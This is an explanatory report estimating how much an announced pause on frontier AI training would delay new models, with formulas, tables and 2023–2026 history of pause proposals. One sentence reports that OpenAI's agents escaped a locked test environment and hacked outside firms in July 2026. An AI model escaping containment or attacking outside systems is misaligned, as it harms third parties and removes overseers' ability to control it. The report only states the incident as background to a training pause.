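# The effect of an announced pause on frontier AI training timelines

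## What a pause would stop, and what a training run needs first

A pause on frontier AI training means that, for a stated period, developers do not start or continue the largest computations that produce new AI models. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Campaigners and researchers have called for a pause since 2023. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers asked for the means to slow down, and the chief executive of Anthropic argued for a slower pace. Most of the public argument has been about whether a pause or slowdown would be wise. This report is about how much later the next models would arrive if a pause came.

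Suppose a six-month pause begins today and one developer's next large training run is nine months from ready. The building that will house the chips has no power yet, and the researchers are still debating the model's design. If these preparations continue during the pause, they finish three months after it ends, and the run starts on the same day it would have started without a pause. A second developer that is three weeks into a training run when the pause begins has to stop the run and loses the full six months.

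Suppose a pause lasts P months and a developer still needs R months of preparation, when the pause begins, before its next large run can start. If preparation continues at full speed, the run starts P − R months late, or on time if R is larger. With a six-month pause, the delay is zero for the first developer, whose R is nine, and six months for the second, whose R is zero. The assumption of full speed is the weak point. If the pause halved the speed of preparation, the first developer would still have six months of work left when the ban lifted, so its run would start in month twelve, three months late. The delay therefore depends on what the preparation consists of and how much of it a pause would slow.

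### How a frontier model is made

A training run is one continuous computation that lasts weeks to months and uses many thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. The developer must first buy or rent the chips and obtain a building with electricity, cooling, and a network fast enough that the chips are not left idle waiting for each other's results. The chips a developer owns or rents at a given time are its compute stock, which it divides among training runs, research, and serving users of its existing models.

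Other teams collect data. The first stage of training needs a very large body of text, code and images. The developer gathers this from the web or licenses it, then removes duplicates and junk. Later stages need tasks that a model can attempt and a program can grade, such as a piece of broken software with tests that a correct repair must pass. Developers call these tasks environments, and a person or a model has to build each one.

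The small experiments come next, though in practice they never really stop. A large run costs too much to do twice, so researchers test ideas on far smaller models. They change the architecture (the layout of the network) or the mixture of data, plot how the error falls as they use more computation, and extend that curve to the size of the run they are planning. The part of the compute stock used for this research is called experiment compute. Engineers write and test the software that keeps thousands of chips synchronized and restarts the job when one fails.

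Pretraining is the first, general stage of training proper. The model predicts what comes next in a piece of data, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its next prediction is slightly better. This repeats over trillions of words. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute, which researchers count in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the data, and then by six. A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of data would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A pause that applies only above a certain size needs a number like this to define that size.

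Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts tasks in the environments, and the training process rewards it for success. A developer can repeat this stage on the same pretrained model, so a newly released model may rest on old pretraining. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reprints a comment in which the economist Samuel Hammond claims that the newest capabilities come mostly from more training of this kind, on older clusters of chips. Hammond gives no figures and was arguing for a slowdown at the time. If he is right, a good part of recent progress did not require a new pretraining run.

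Testing and release come last. The developer measures what the finished model can do, looks for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, adds safeguards, and offers the model to customers or keeps it for its own staff.

In practice, these stages overlap within a company. While it tests one model, it may be pretraining the next and preparing for the one after that with a few hundred small experiments and construction work. When a pause begins, every developer will have several models at different stages.

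### What a ban on large runs would reach

The first prominent proposal for a pause was narrow. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it did not specify. It noted that most researchers accept total computation as a good proxy for how powerful a model is. The institute said it was not asking for a stop to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

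A rule of that kind stops pretraining above the threshold. Whether it also stops RL training depends on how it is drafted. A rule that counts each continuous run separately allows a long series of RL runs, each below the threshold, while a rule that counts all the compute a developer has used on a model since the start of pretraining stops them.

A ban on large training runs would leave most other AI development work unaffected. Hammond's list of the work behind a model includes training before and after the pretraining stage ends, creating environments, generating data, evaluation, algorithm design, low-level code for the chips, systems engineering and the search for better architectures. The ban would affect only the training. Construction and chip deliveries would continue, researchers would keep running small experiments, and a developer could test and release a model that finished training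 the day before the pause. Some proposals for an international treaty would also restrict dangerous research, which would limit the preparation for training runs as well.

A pause would also free the chips that the forbidden run would have used. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* names two main uses for compute freed by a limit on frontier development: earning revenue, most obviously by serving existing models, and safety research. That proposal includes requirements on how companies allocate their compute. Under a plain ban on large runs, without such requirements, a developer could also use the chips for experiments to prepare for the next run.

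### Two delays and two dates

Launch delay is how much later a training run starts because of a pause, and capability delay is how much later a given level of ability arrives. The two can differ a good deal. Suppose a pause holds up a pretraining run for six months, and in the meantime the developer improves its RL training and gets most of the ability it wanted from its existing model. The launch delay is six months, but the capability delay is perhaps one or two. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less training compute, can also shorten the capability delay, because a run small enough to be permitted under the pause may then be enough to reach that ability.

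A pause can also restrict how a model is used without forbidding any training run. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Any delay this causes comes from slower research, which could postpone a new ability and eventually a launch.

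There is a similar gap between the day a pause is announced and the day it takes effect. Laws and treaties usually take effect some time after the public hears of them, and developers can keep preparing in the meantime. If a government announced a six-month pause today that took effect in five months, the developer that is nine months from ready would be ready four months into the pause and would lose two months waiting for it to end. If the pause took effect today, that developer would lose no time. A developer with a run almost ready would have an obvious reason to start it early, particularly if the pause exempted runs already under way.

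When a company pauses voluntarily, the delay can come before the announcement. Anthropic's decision to hold back the pretraining of its next model made headlines on November 30, 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the share prospectus it filed on October 26. The post also notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date. Any estimate of launch delay has this problem, because it compares the date a run started with the date it would otherwise have started, and usually only the developer knows the second date.

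### What has been proposed

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 is the clearest case of a pause in the strict sense. It called on all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. This would have bound very few companies, since by the institute's own account only a very small pool could train at that scale. Six months was the minimum, and the institute expected the governance measures it wanted, such as oversight of large pools of computing power, to take longer. No developer announced a pause in response and no government imposed one, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company was not training GPT-5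 at the time.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside firms. The incident led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading developers published the second text, a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". People at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed it, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

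*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces the letter's full text and counts 1,224 signatories. The letter specifies neither a length nor a threshold for a pause. Its signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI systems. They say that society may need the option to gain more time, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. The letter would therefore bind nobody at present. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, which committed them to little, since it calls for the ability to slow down but leaves open when anyone should use it.

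In August, Senator Bernie Sanders went further and told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development outright, warning that the Senate would act if they did not. His letter, which thezvi prints, again did not say how long the pause should last.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September (Amodei, 2026). He proposes slowing the rate of improvement in three steps, but writes that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the first step, each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The third extends coordination to authoritarian states, as far as anyone can verify compliance.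 The figure people quote from the essay, "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", refers to a delay in capability, not the length of a ban on training. Amodei thinks this extra time would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi judges that both companies have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full access promised. The other two steps depend on governments, which at first responded poorly. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump said no to a slowdown and Beijing spoke of a "Cold War playbook". Washington has since set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) welcomes the hotline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but it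 doesn't limit anyone's training.

That November follow-up calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes legislation instead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model, and regulators could block training they judged too dangerous. Amodei also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to improve its successors. A regulator's block would last until the developer satisfied the regulator, so P in the arithmetic above would be unknown when the pause began, and the developer could not plan its preparations around an end date.

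There are three competing answers to how much a pause of known length, such as the six months proposed in 2023, would delay frontier training. The first is that it would cause no delay, because the next large run would not have been ready to start before the pause ended. The second is that the run would start late, but developers would make up the lost time with the chips and better methods that accumulated while they waited. The third is that the pause would delay training by its full length or more, because developers need large runs to prepare the next ones and cannot restart at full speed.

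## The view that a short pause would be absorbed by preparation

Many people who discussed the 2023 open letter believed that the leading developers were more than six months away from their next large training runs, and that the proposed pause would therefore cause no delay. Some of them supported the letter anyway.

### What people said in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Scott Alexander summarized a debate among forecasters, activists and researchers who all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about pausing it. His Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* reports that most people expected AI companies to need "more than six months of preliminary work" before training their next big model, so a plain six-month pause would be "useless". The organizers could not find any participant willing to argue for one. Alexander does not say how many people held this view or why, and only the companies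 knew their own schedules, so his report shows that the belief was common but not that it was right.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had come to a similar view when the letter appeared in March 2023, though for different reasons. He did not know whether OpenAI had started training GPT-5. If it had, he wrote, the pause would delay that run by six months, and perhaps similar runs at Google and Anthropic. He still expected "very little impact on the pace of progress", because the companies could keep gathering data, including from their own users, experimenting with fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples), and improving their techniques. OpenAI could use the chips meant for GPT-5 to run GPT-4 in the meantime, and GPT-5 would eventually benefit from almost six months of extra progress.

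Mowshowitz allows that the training run might start late, so his claim is about capability delay more than launch delay. His last point, that the late run would be a better one, is part of a separate view that developers make up lost time. The argument that preparation would absorb a short pause depends only on his list of the work that could continue.

Mowshowitz still welcomed the letter. He valued the pause almost entirely as practice in coordination. Developers often refuse to cooperate because they don't believe that others will, and a small joint sacrifice might give them some reason to believe it. He also told the letter's opponents that a pause that hardly slowed anything could hardly do the damage to progress that they feared. When others asked why the letter said six months, he answered that six weeks was too short to accomplish anything and that nobody would agree to six years.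 This implies, though he did not say so, that a pause developers might plausibly accept is likely to require little sacrifice from them.

At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 13, 2023, Sam Altman said that an earlier version of the letter had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," he said, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). He added that the letter was "sort of silly" in that sense, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says There’s No Chat GPT-5 to Worry About…Yet*. He also said that OpenAI was doing other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

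Altman was more exact than "some time" on May 16, when he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI was not training what would become GPT-5 and had no plans to do so in the next six months. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* attributes this answer to the senator who asked the question, but the words are clearly Altman's. In June he told an audience in India that GPT-5 was "nowhere close". The company was still looking for new ideas it thought the model needed and could not yet begin concrete work, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023).

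Altman had an interest in making the letter look irrelevant, and there was some evidence against his account. The Decoder notes that Morgan Stanley analysts claimed in February, based on Nvidia's sales of graphics chips, that GPT-5 was already in training. That inference was weak because OpenAI also needed chips to run ChatGPT, and Altman told the senators that the company was so short of them that it would welcome less use of its products. The letter's drafters apparently also believed that OpenAI had started training GPT-5.

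### The argument as a calculation

The previous section gave the delay as P − R when preparation continues at full speed, where P is the length of the pause and R is the remaining preparation time. A third quantity covers the case in which it doesn't. Let b be the share of preparation that the pause also blocks, so that work proceeds at 1 − b of its normal speed. The launch delay is then

**the larger of P − R and b × P.**

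During the pause, the developer completes (1 − b) × P months' worth of preparation. If that finishes the preparation, the run still can't start until the ban ends, so it starts P − R months late. Otherwise, R − (1 − b) × P months of work remain when the ban ends, and the run starts in month R + b × P instead of month R, which is b × P months late. The figures below are invented for illustration and all use a six-month pause.

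| Position when the pause begins | R (months) | b | P − R | b × P | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine months from ready, preparation unaffected | 9 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Two months from ready, preparation unaffected | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Nine months from ready, preparation at half speed | 9 | 0.5 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Run already under way | 0 | no preparation left | 6 | none | 6 |

Only the first row shows full absorption, which requires both that R be at least as long as P and that b be zero. If a pause blocks even a tenth of the preparation, the developer in that row starts about 18 days late.

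Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the 2023 letter, reminded the same Senate hearing that the letter did not call for a pause on other research. So b would have been close to zero, though probably not exactly zero, because some research needs large models to test ideas on. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a pause might slow the improvement of methods "very slightly" for this reason.

The length of the pause also matters. If R is nine months and b is zero, a developer loses nothing from a six-month pause, three months from a one-year pause, and fifteen months from a two-year pause. Once the preparation has run out, the developer loses a full month for every further month of pause. The argument therefore works only for pauses shorter than the preparation that remains.

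The formula also treats preparation as a single stream of work, when in practice several streams proceed in parallel and the training run has to wait for the slowest. A developer might need nine more months to finish a building and four more months of research. If the pause stops the research completely for six months, the research is done in month ten, and the run starts only one month late because it would have waited nine months for the building anyway. If research needed nine months and the building four, the same pause would delay the run by the full six. The delay depends on whether the pause blocks the task that finishes last, which a single average share for b can't show.

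### What happened between March and September 2023

A six-month pause starting when the letter appeared in late March 2023 would have ended in late September. The dates on which developers would have trained their models without a pause are usually unknown, but here they are the actual training dates, because no pause took place.

OpenAI's timeline fits the argument well. On May 28, 2024, fourteen months after the letter, OpenAI (2024) said in a notice about a new safety committee that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". It did not name the model, which Fortune (2024) took to be the successor to the one then behind ChatGPT. Even if "recently" covers the previous four months, OpenAI still had about ten months of preparation left when the pause would have begun. Altman's statement to the Senate gives a lower limit that does not depend on the meaning of "recently". He said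 in mid-May 2023 that OpenAI had no plans to start training for six months. If OpenAI kept to its plans, training began no earlier than mid-November, about seven and a half months after the letter. On either estimate R was longer than P, so a pause that left preparation alone would have ended before OpenAI was ready to train.

The gap between OpenAI's large training runs was unusually long after GPT-4. Altman told senators that the company had spent well over six months testing GPT-4 after training it, so training must have ended by September 2022. About a year and a half then passed before OpenAI began training its next frontier model. For most of that time, OpenAI could have accepted a six-month ban on starting that training without changing its schedule.

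It is less clear whether preparation would have absorbed a six-month pause that began a few months later, in October 2023, about when Alexander was writing. That pause would have ended in April 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced that training had begun, so the remaining preparation might have been just long enough to cover the pause, or it might have been too short.

OpenAI may have carried out at least one new training run of roughly GPT-4's size in or near the window, for a model released between its flagships. GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation models use, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2 × 10²⁵ and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵. It lists all three separately, which suggests a new run because its stated practice is not to count models that merely build on an earlier large one. It is impossible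 to say whether the pause would have applied to such a run, because the training dates are uncertain and the estimates are too rough to distinguish 2.1 from 2.2. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, which it used for GPT-4o, the results were wrong by an average factor of 2.2.

Google is the clearest counterexample. At its developer conference on May 10, 2023, about six weeks after the letter, Google (2023) said that Gemini, its next-generation model, was "still in training". The company described the work as early but was already seeing abilities that its previous models lacked, so at least a partly trained model existed. If the run had started before the letter, a pause would have interrupted it and delayed it by six months. If it started after the letter, R was at most six weeks and the delay would have been at least four and a half months.

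Gemini was also large enough for the pause to cover. Epoch AI estimates that training Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest version, took 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 2.4 times its figure for GPT-4, though both estimates are rough. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, expected an even bigger gap, predicting that Google would exceed GPT-4's pretraining compute by a factor of five before the end of the year. Google did not say in May which size of Gemini it was training, and the largest may have started later than the others. It can't have started much later, because Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, announced the finished family on December 6. Google had to do fine-tuning and safety tests before then, so at least part of the training almost certainly took place before the end of September.

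Google's loss would have depended partly on how the rule measured size. If the ban took effect only when a run passed GPT-4's total training compute, Google could have completed about 42 percent of a run of Ultra's size before stopping. A four-month run that began on the first day of the pause would have reached the limit after about seven weeks, and Google would have lost a little over four of the six months.

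The pause could also have delayed a second Google run. On August 28, Patel and Nishball reported that the next iteration of Gemini had "already begun training". That was five months into the window, so the pause would have delayed this run by at least a month even if nothing else had gone wrong. The delay would probably have been longer if the run needed the same chips as the first Gemini, or lessons from training it. Patel and Nishball did not identify the model. If it was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google announced the following February, Epoch AI's rough estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put its training compute below GPT-4's, and a pause defined by compute might not have applied to it.

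Anthropic's position is much harder to reconstruct. Its strongest model of the following year, Claude 3 Opus, came out in March 2024. Epoch AI estimates, again from benchmark scores, that training it took 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly less than GPT-4, but the typical error gives a range of about 0.7 to 3.5 × 10²⁵, so Claude 3 Opus may have used more compute than GPT-4 or less. The release date alone is not enough to tell whether Anthropic trained the model before or after late September. The pause might have delayed the model by months, had no effect because Anthropic was still preparing to train it, or exempted it as too small.

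Few other companies were close to surpassing GPT-4. Inflection AI, a startup, reported using 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Inflection-2, about half the estimate for GPT-4. Mowshowitz thought in March 2023 that at most four organizations could train anything above GPT-4 in the next six months. Among the three best-known developers, preparation would have absorbed the pause for OpenAI's next flagship model but not for Google, and the evidence for Anthropic is inconclusive.

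### Why one developer's schedule is not the industry's

As far as anyone can tell, Altman's statement accurately described OpenAI's plans. It would have been wrong as a forecast for the industry, because Google was training a model larger than GPT-4 at about the time he made it. The main objection to the absorption view is that developers don't start their runs together. A pause that comes while one company is between runs will interrupt another's, and the more companies there are, the less likely it is that all of them will be between runs when a pause begins.

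For a rough estimate of the delay, suppose that every developer starts one large run a year, each run lasts three months, and the starting dates are spread evenly across the year. A six-month pause then begins without warning, stopping training but not preparation. A quarter of the developers are in the middle of a run and lose six months. Half would have started a run during the pause and lose between zero and six months, averaging three. The remaining quarter would have started their next run after the pause ended, so they lose nothing. The average delay across all developers is three months, counting only the first affected run at each. If developers started a large run only every two years, the average would fall to a month and a half.

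These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that preparation may absorb the whole pause for a single developer but absorbs only part of it for an industry with staggered runs. That part was half the pause in the first version and three quarters in the second, and it shrinks as runs become longer or more frequent.

Large training runs have become far more common since 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, GPT-4 was the first model to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, in March 2023, and by June 2025 there were more than 30 publicly announced models above that level, an average of slightly more than one a month. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level, as in the 2023 letter, would therefore cover many more runs today than it would have then. A threshold that rose with the frontier would cover fewer, because the frontier had moved well above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025 (Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶).

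Defenders of the absorption view can reasonably reply that most people care about when the world's most capable model will arrive, not about the average developer, and that this date depends mainly on the leading company. In 2023 that was OpenAI, which had already released GPT-4 while Gemini was still in training. A six-month delay would have moved Gemini's announcement from December 2023 to the middle of 2024, so Google would have taken longer to catch up. OpenAI's next flagship run would still have started on the same day in 2024, unless the absence of a rival had affected its plans.

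The reply works as long as the leader also has the longest wait until its next run, and in 2023 that was largely luck. It also depends on what "ahead" means. OpenAI had the best publicly available model, but by Epoch's figures Google was carrying out the larger training run. If the frontier is measured by training compute, a pause in March 2023 would have stopped the world's leading run.

The effect of a pause depends less on luck if someone can choose its date. Astral Codex Ten describes a "surgical pause", in which developers or governments wait to pause until dangerous AI is close, so that safety researchers have advanced models to study. Under the formula, the date also affects the length of the delay. A six-month pause would not have delayed OpenAI in the spring of 2023, but it would have delayed it by up to six months a year later, when OpenAI was about to start its next frontier run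 or had just done so. A pause that begins as soon as enough people agree to it can't be timed this way. It is also much less likely to fall between a leading developer's runs now that frontier developers train almost continuously.

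## The view that lost time would be made up afterwards

Zvi Mowshowitz thought in 2023 that if a pause delayed GPT-5, the model would at least benefit from almost six months of extra progress. Other writers go further and expect developers to recover some or all of the lost time. Chip deliveries and research continue during a pause, so developers end it with more computing power and need less of it to reach a given level of ability. They can then finish the planned run faster or train a larger model than planned.

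Compute overhang is the usual name for computing power that builds up during a pause, while nobody may use it for large training runs, and allows a sudden jump afterwards. *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 AI Impacts post by Zach Stein-Perlman, measures it by how far leading developers could quickly scale up their training compute if they wanted to and the rules let them.

Stein-Perlman compares two simplified accounts of a pause. In the catch-up account, a developer returns to an underlying curve of progress as soon as the pause ends. A six-month pause then delays AI models due during it or soon after, but a model due two years later arrives on time. In the other account, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so every later model comes six months late. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere in the middle but says he doesn't know where.

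### How much time a faster run recovers

Extra chips alone could recover some of the time lost to a pause. For example, a hypothetical developer has a four-month training run ready to start on the day a six-month pause begins, and its compute stock grows by a factor of 2.2 a year. When the pause ends, the stock is √2.2, or about 1.48, times as large. If the developer gives the run the same share of its chips as it had planned, and the run speeds up in proportion, training takes about 2.7 months instead of four. The run finishes 8.7 months after the pause began, rather than four, so the model is 4.7 months late and the developer has recovered 1.3 of the six months.

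A growth factor of 2.2 is close to the 2.25 a year that the AI 2027 scenario's *Compute Forecast* projects for the world's AI chips up to December 2027, but it is low for a leading developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's compute grew more than fourfold in a year, from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025.

Better methods would help too. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year, with a range of two to six. In general, if the run would have taken D months, the pause lasts P months, and compute and methods together improve by a factor G a year, the run finishes P − D × (1 − G^(−P/12)) months late. For the four-month run, the formula gives these results:

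| Pause (months) | Growth in compute stock per year | Gain from methods per year | Length of late run (months) | Finish delayed by (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2× | none | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 4× | none | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 4× | 3× | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 4× | none | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 4× | 3× | 0.3 | 8.3 |

However fast the chips and methods improve, the developer can't recover more than the four months the run would have taken. A six-month pause therefore delays the end of this run by at least two months, and a one-year pause delays it by at least eight.

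To recover all the lost time, the developer would have to skip a training run. Suppose it had planned a second, larger run for the month in which the pause ends. It could drop the first run and start the second on schedule. The first model would never appear, but the second and all later models would arrive on their original dates. In practice, the catch-up model means skipping a run in this way, which works only if the developer can do the larger run properly without having done the smaller one.

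### What decides whether developers catch up

AI Impacts gives learning from earlier runs as the simplest reason to doubt that developers would fully catch up. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP (about twenty times Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok-3) would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though Stein-Perlman doesn't know how much better. He also asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been much weaker, chips alone can't return a developer to the pre-pause trend, and catching up depends heavily on where better methods come from. Small experiments could still produce some of them, but others appear, or become worth using, only at large scale, and a pause would delay those.

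Whether developers could make up lost time also depends on why they don't already train much larger models. If money is the only limit, a developer with more chips can do a bigger run. But spending far beyond any previous run may bring almost no benefit, because nobody yet knows how to use so much compute well. In that case, chips that accumulated during a pause would sit partly idle, or go to other work, until developers had completed runs of intermediate sizes.

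AI progress also drives further progress. New models help with research and bring in revenue, which pays for more chips. They attract investors and skilled staff, and their users generate data. A pause loses whatever the missing model would have contributed, so Stein-Perlman thinks a return to the old curve is even less realistic than it first looks. The loss is smaller when the pause covers only training, since developers can keep selling their existing models. But he doubts that they would make up for it by finding better methods faster, because he can't think of a good reason why a developer would have been neglecting methods before the pause.

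How the restriction ends matters as much as the technology. If a cap on training compute expires, a court strikes it down, or a government alarmed by a rival country's progress repeals it, developers could use their accumulated chips at once. If the permitted size of a training run rose in steps instead, they would have to wait for each increase. A fixed-length pause, like the six-month one proposed in 2023, ends suddenly unless something replaces it.

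Developers that rent their chips could find it hard to make up lost time if a general pause ended suddenly, because every developer would want extra capacity in the same weeks. A single company returning from its own voluntary pause could rent that capacity for a few weeks and shorten its training run.

### The longest worthwhile training run

Progress in chips and methods also limits how long it makes sense to train. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, imagine a researcher who must deliver a model by a deadline T and has to choose a starting time S. A later start gives access to better hardware but leaves less time to use it. If the computation per dollar that hardware delivers grows exponentially at rate g, the total by the deadline is proportional to

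**e^(gS) × (T − S).**

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g. In this model, a run longer than 1/g is a mistake, because a competitor who started later with better equipment could do more computation by the same date.

The limit depends on what g includes. If g includes only hardware improvement, which Sevilla and colleagues put at 0.28 a year, the limit is about 3.6 years. Including better methods lowers it to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well lowers it to six and a half months. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer keeps buying chips and adding them during the run, which gives a limit of 10.2 months.

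Epoch AI has since repeated the calculation with newer rates. If methods improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the limit is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. Across 38 large language models, training time at the frontier has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continued, training runs would reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

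The calculation implies that a pause delays the finish of a long run less than that of a short one. At Epoch AI's rates, hardware and methods together become about twice as effective in six months. A twelve-month run that starts six months late then needs only six months and finishes on time. With the same delay, an 8.6-month run finishes about 1.7 months late, and a four-month run finishes four months late. Recent runs are probably closer to four months than to nine. In its estimates of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes that one large run takes between 90 and 165 days. If training times keep growing, the same pause will delay finishing dates less than it does now.

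These figures assume that the developer buys its hardware when the run starts. A paused developer may already have a full cluster, and those chips don't improve during the pause, so it gains only from better methods and any chips it adds. If the pause interrupts a run, the developer gains even less. It can save the half-trained model and resume on more chips, as Sevilla and colleagues note, but the training method is largely fixed from the start, and the developer may have to start over to use a better one.

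The LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which a student wrote in a mentorship program with Epoch AI, tests whether developers plan this way and finds little sign that they do. In a set of 95 runs, the average run used chips that were two and a half years out of date, and longer runs delivered much more computation per dollar, so developers could have gained by training longer. New generations of chips arrive only every year or two, so a six-month pause might bring a much better generation or no new one.

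The data are weak evidence about the frontier, because even the subset of large runs begins at 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/200,000 of the estimate for GPT-4. The longest run in the set lasted six months, which is consistent with most of the limits that Sevilla and colleagues derived. In a reply, Epoch AI accepts that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the disadvantage of a late release, and defends the calculation only as an upper bound of about a year. The post also points out that training can't spread over an unlimited number of chips, so the proportional speed-up in the example above is optimistic.

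### Overhang as an argument against pausing

Critics have used overhang mainly to argue that a pause would be dangerous. Nora Belrose, in *AI pause will likely backfire*, notes that most proposals would not restrict chip research. If the price-performance of chips keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times higher after a ten-year pause and 256 times higher after twenty years. If the pause ended all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately, and Belrose expects a rapid and fairly discontinuous jump in AI capabilities. Ending the pause gradually would only partly help, because the hardware developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubts that governments would manage a careful phase-out.

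At the same doubling rate, price-performance rises by only about 15 percent in six months, so most of the growth in the worked example has to come from developers buying more chips rather than from better chips. Belrose's argument is much stronger for a ten-year pause than for the one the 2023 letter proposed.

Matthew Barnett, another critic, argued that a large overhang could lengthen the delay instead of shortening it. The longer a pause had lasted, the larger the jump people would expect when it ended. If that prospect frightened governments, society might extend the pause repeatedly, relax it very slowly, or hesitate to end it.

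In 2023, Sam Altman also cited overhang as a reason for OpenAI to move quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this an excuse, since Altman then rushed to build far more computing hardware. That is a fair point about his motives, but it isn't evidence about whether developers would catch up after a pause. A faster build-out would leave them with more chips for catching up.

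### The search for overhang in other technologies

If progress normally catches up after an interruption, there should be examples from other technologies. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looks for them and concludes that there are none.

He went through several hundred graphs from two collections, one of 21 case studies of technological progress and one of 135 records of cost and production, looking for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found that pattern, he checked its cause. To count as overhang, the pause had to come from outside the technology, such as from a war or a law, and the recovery had to come from an input that had kept improving in the meantime, as chips might during an AI pause. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

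The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and there was no significant progress again until 1963. Engines improved greatly in the meantime, especially jet engines, which private buyers could not easily get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Speeds then rose very fast for two years, but progress stopped again before they quite reached the old trend. Few people were spending much money on the record, which may be why nobody had tried a jet engine sooner.

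The graph for optical cables looked most like overhang, because progress paused and then returned fully to its trend. The cause was technical, as the next generation of cable needed three changes to work at once. Particle accelerators show similar steps for similar reasons. Heninger could not find usable prices for alcohol before and after Prohibition, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. He adds that nobody expects overhang in nuclear power. Its supporters hope that looser rules would cut construction costs by a factor of ten, while the 1960s trend, extended to the present, would imply a factor of a million.

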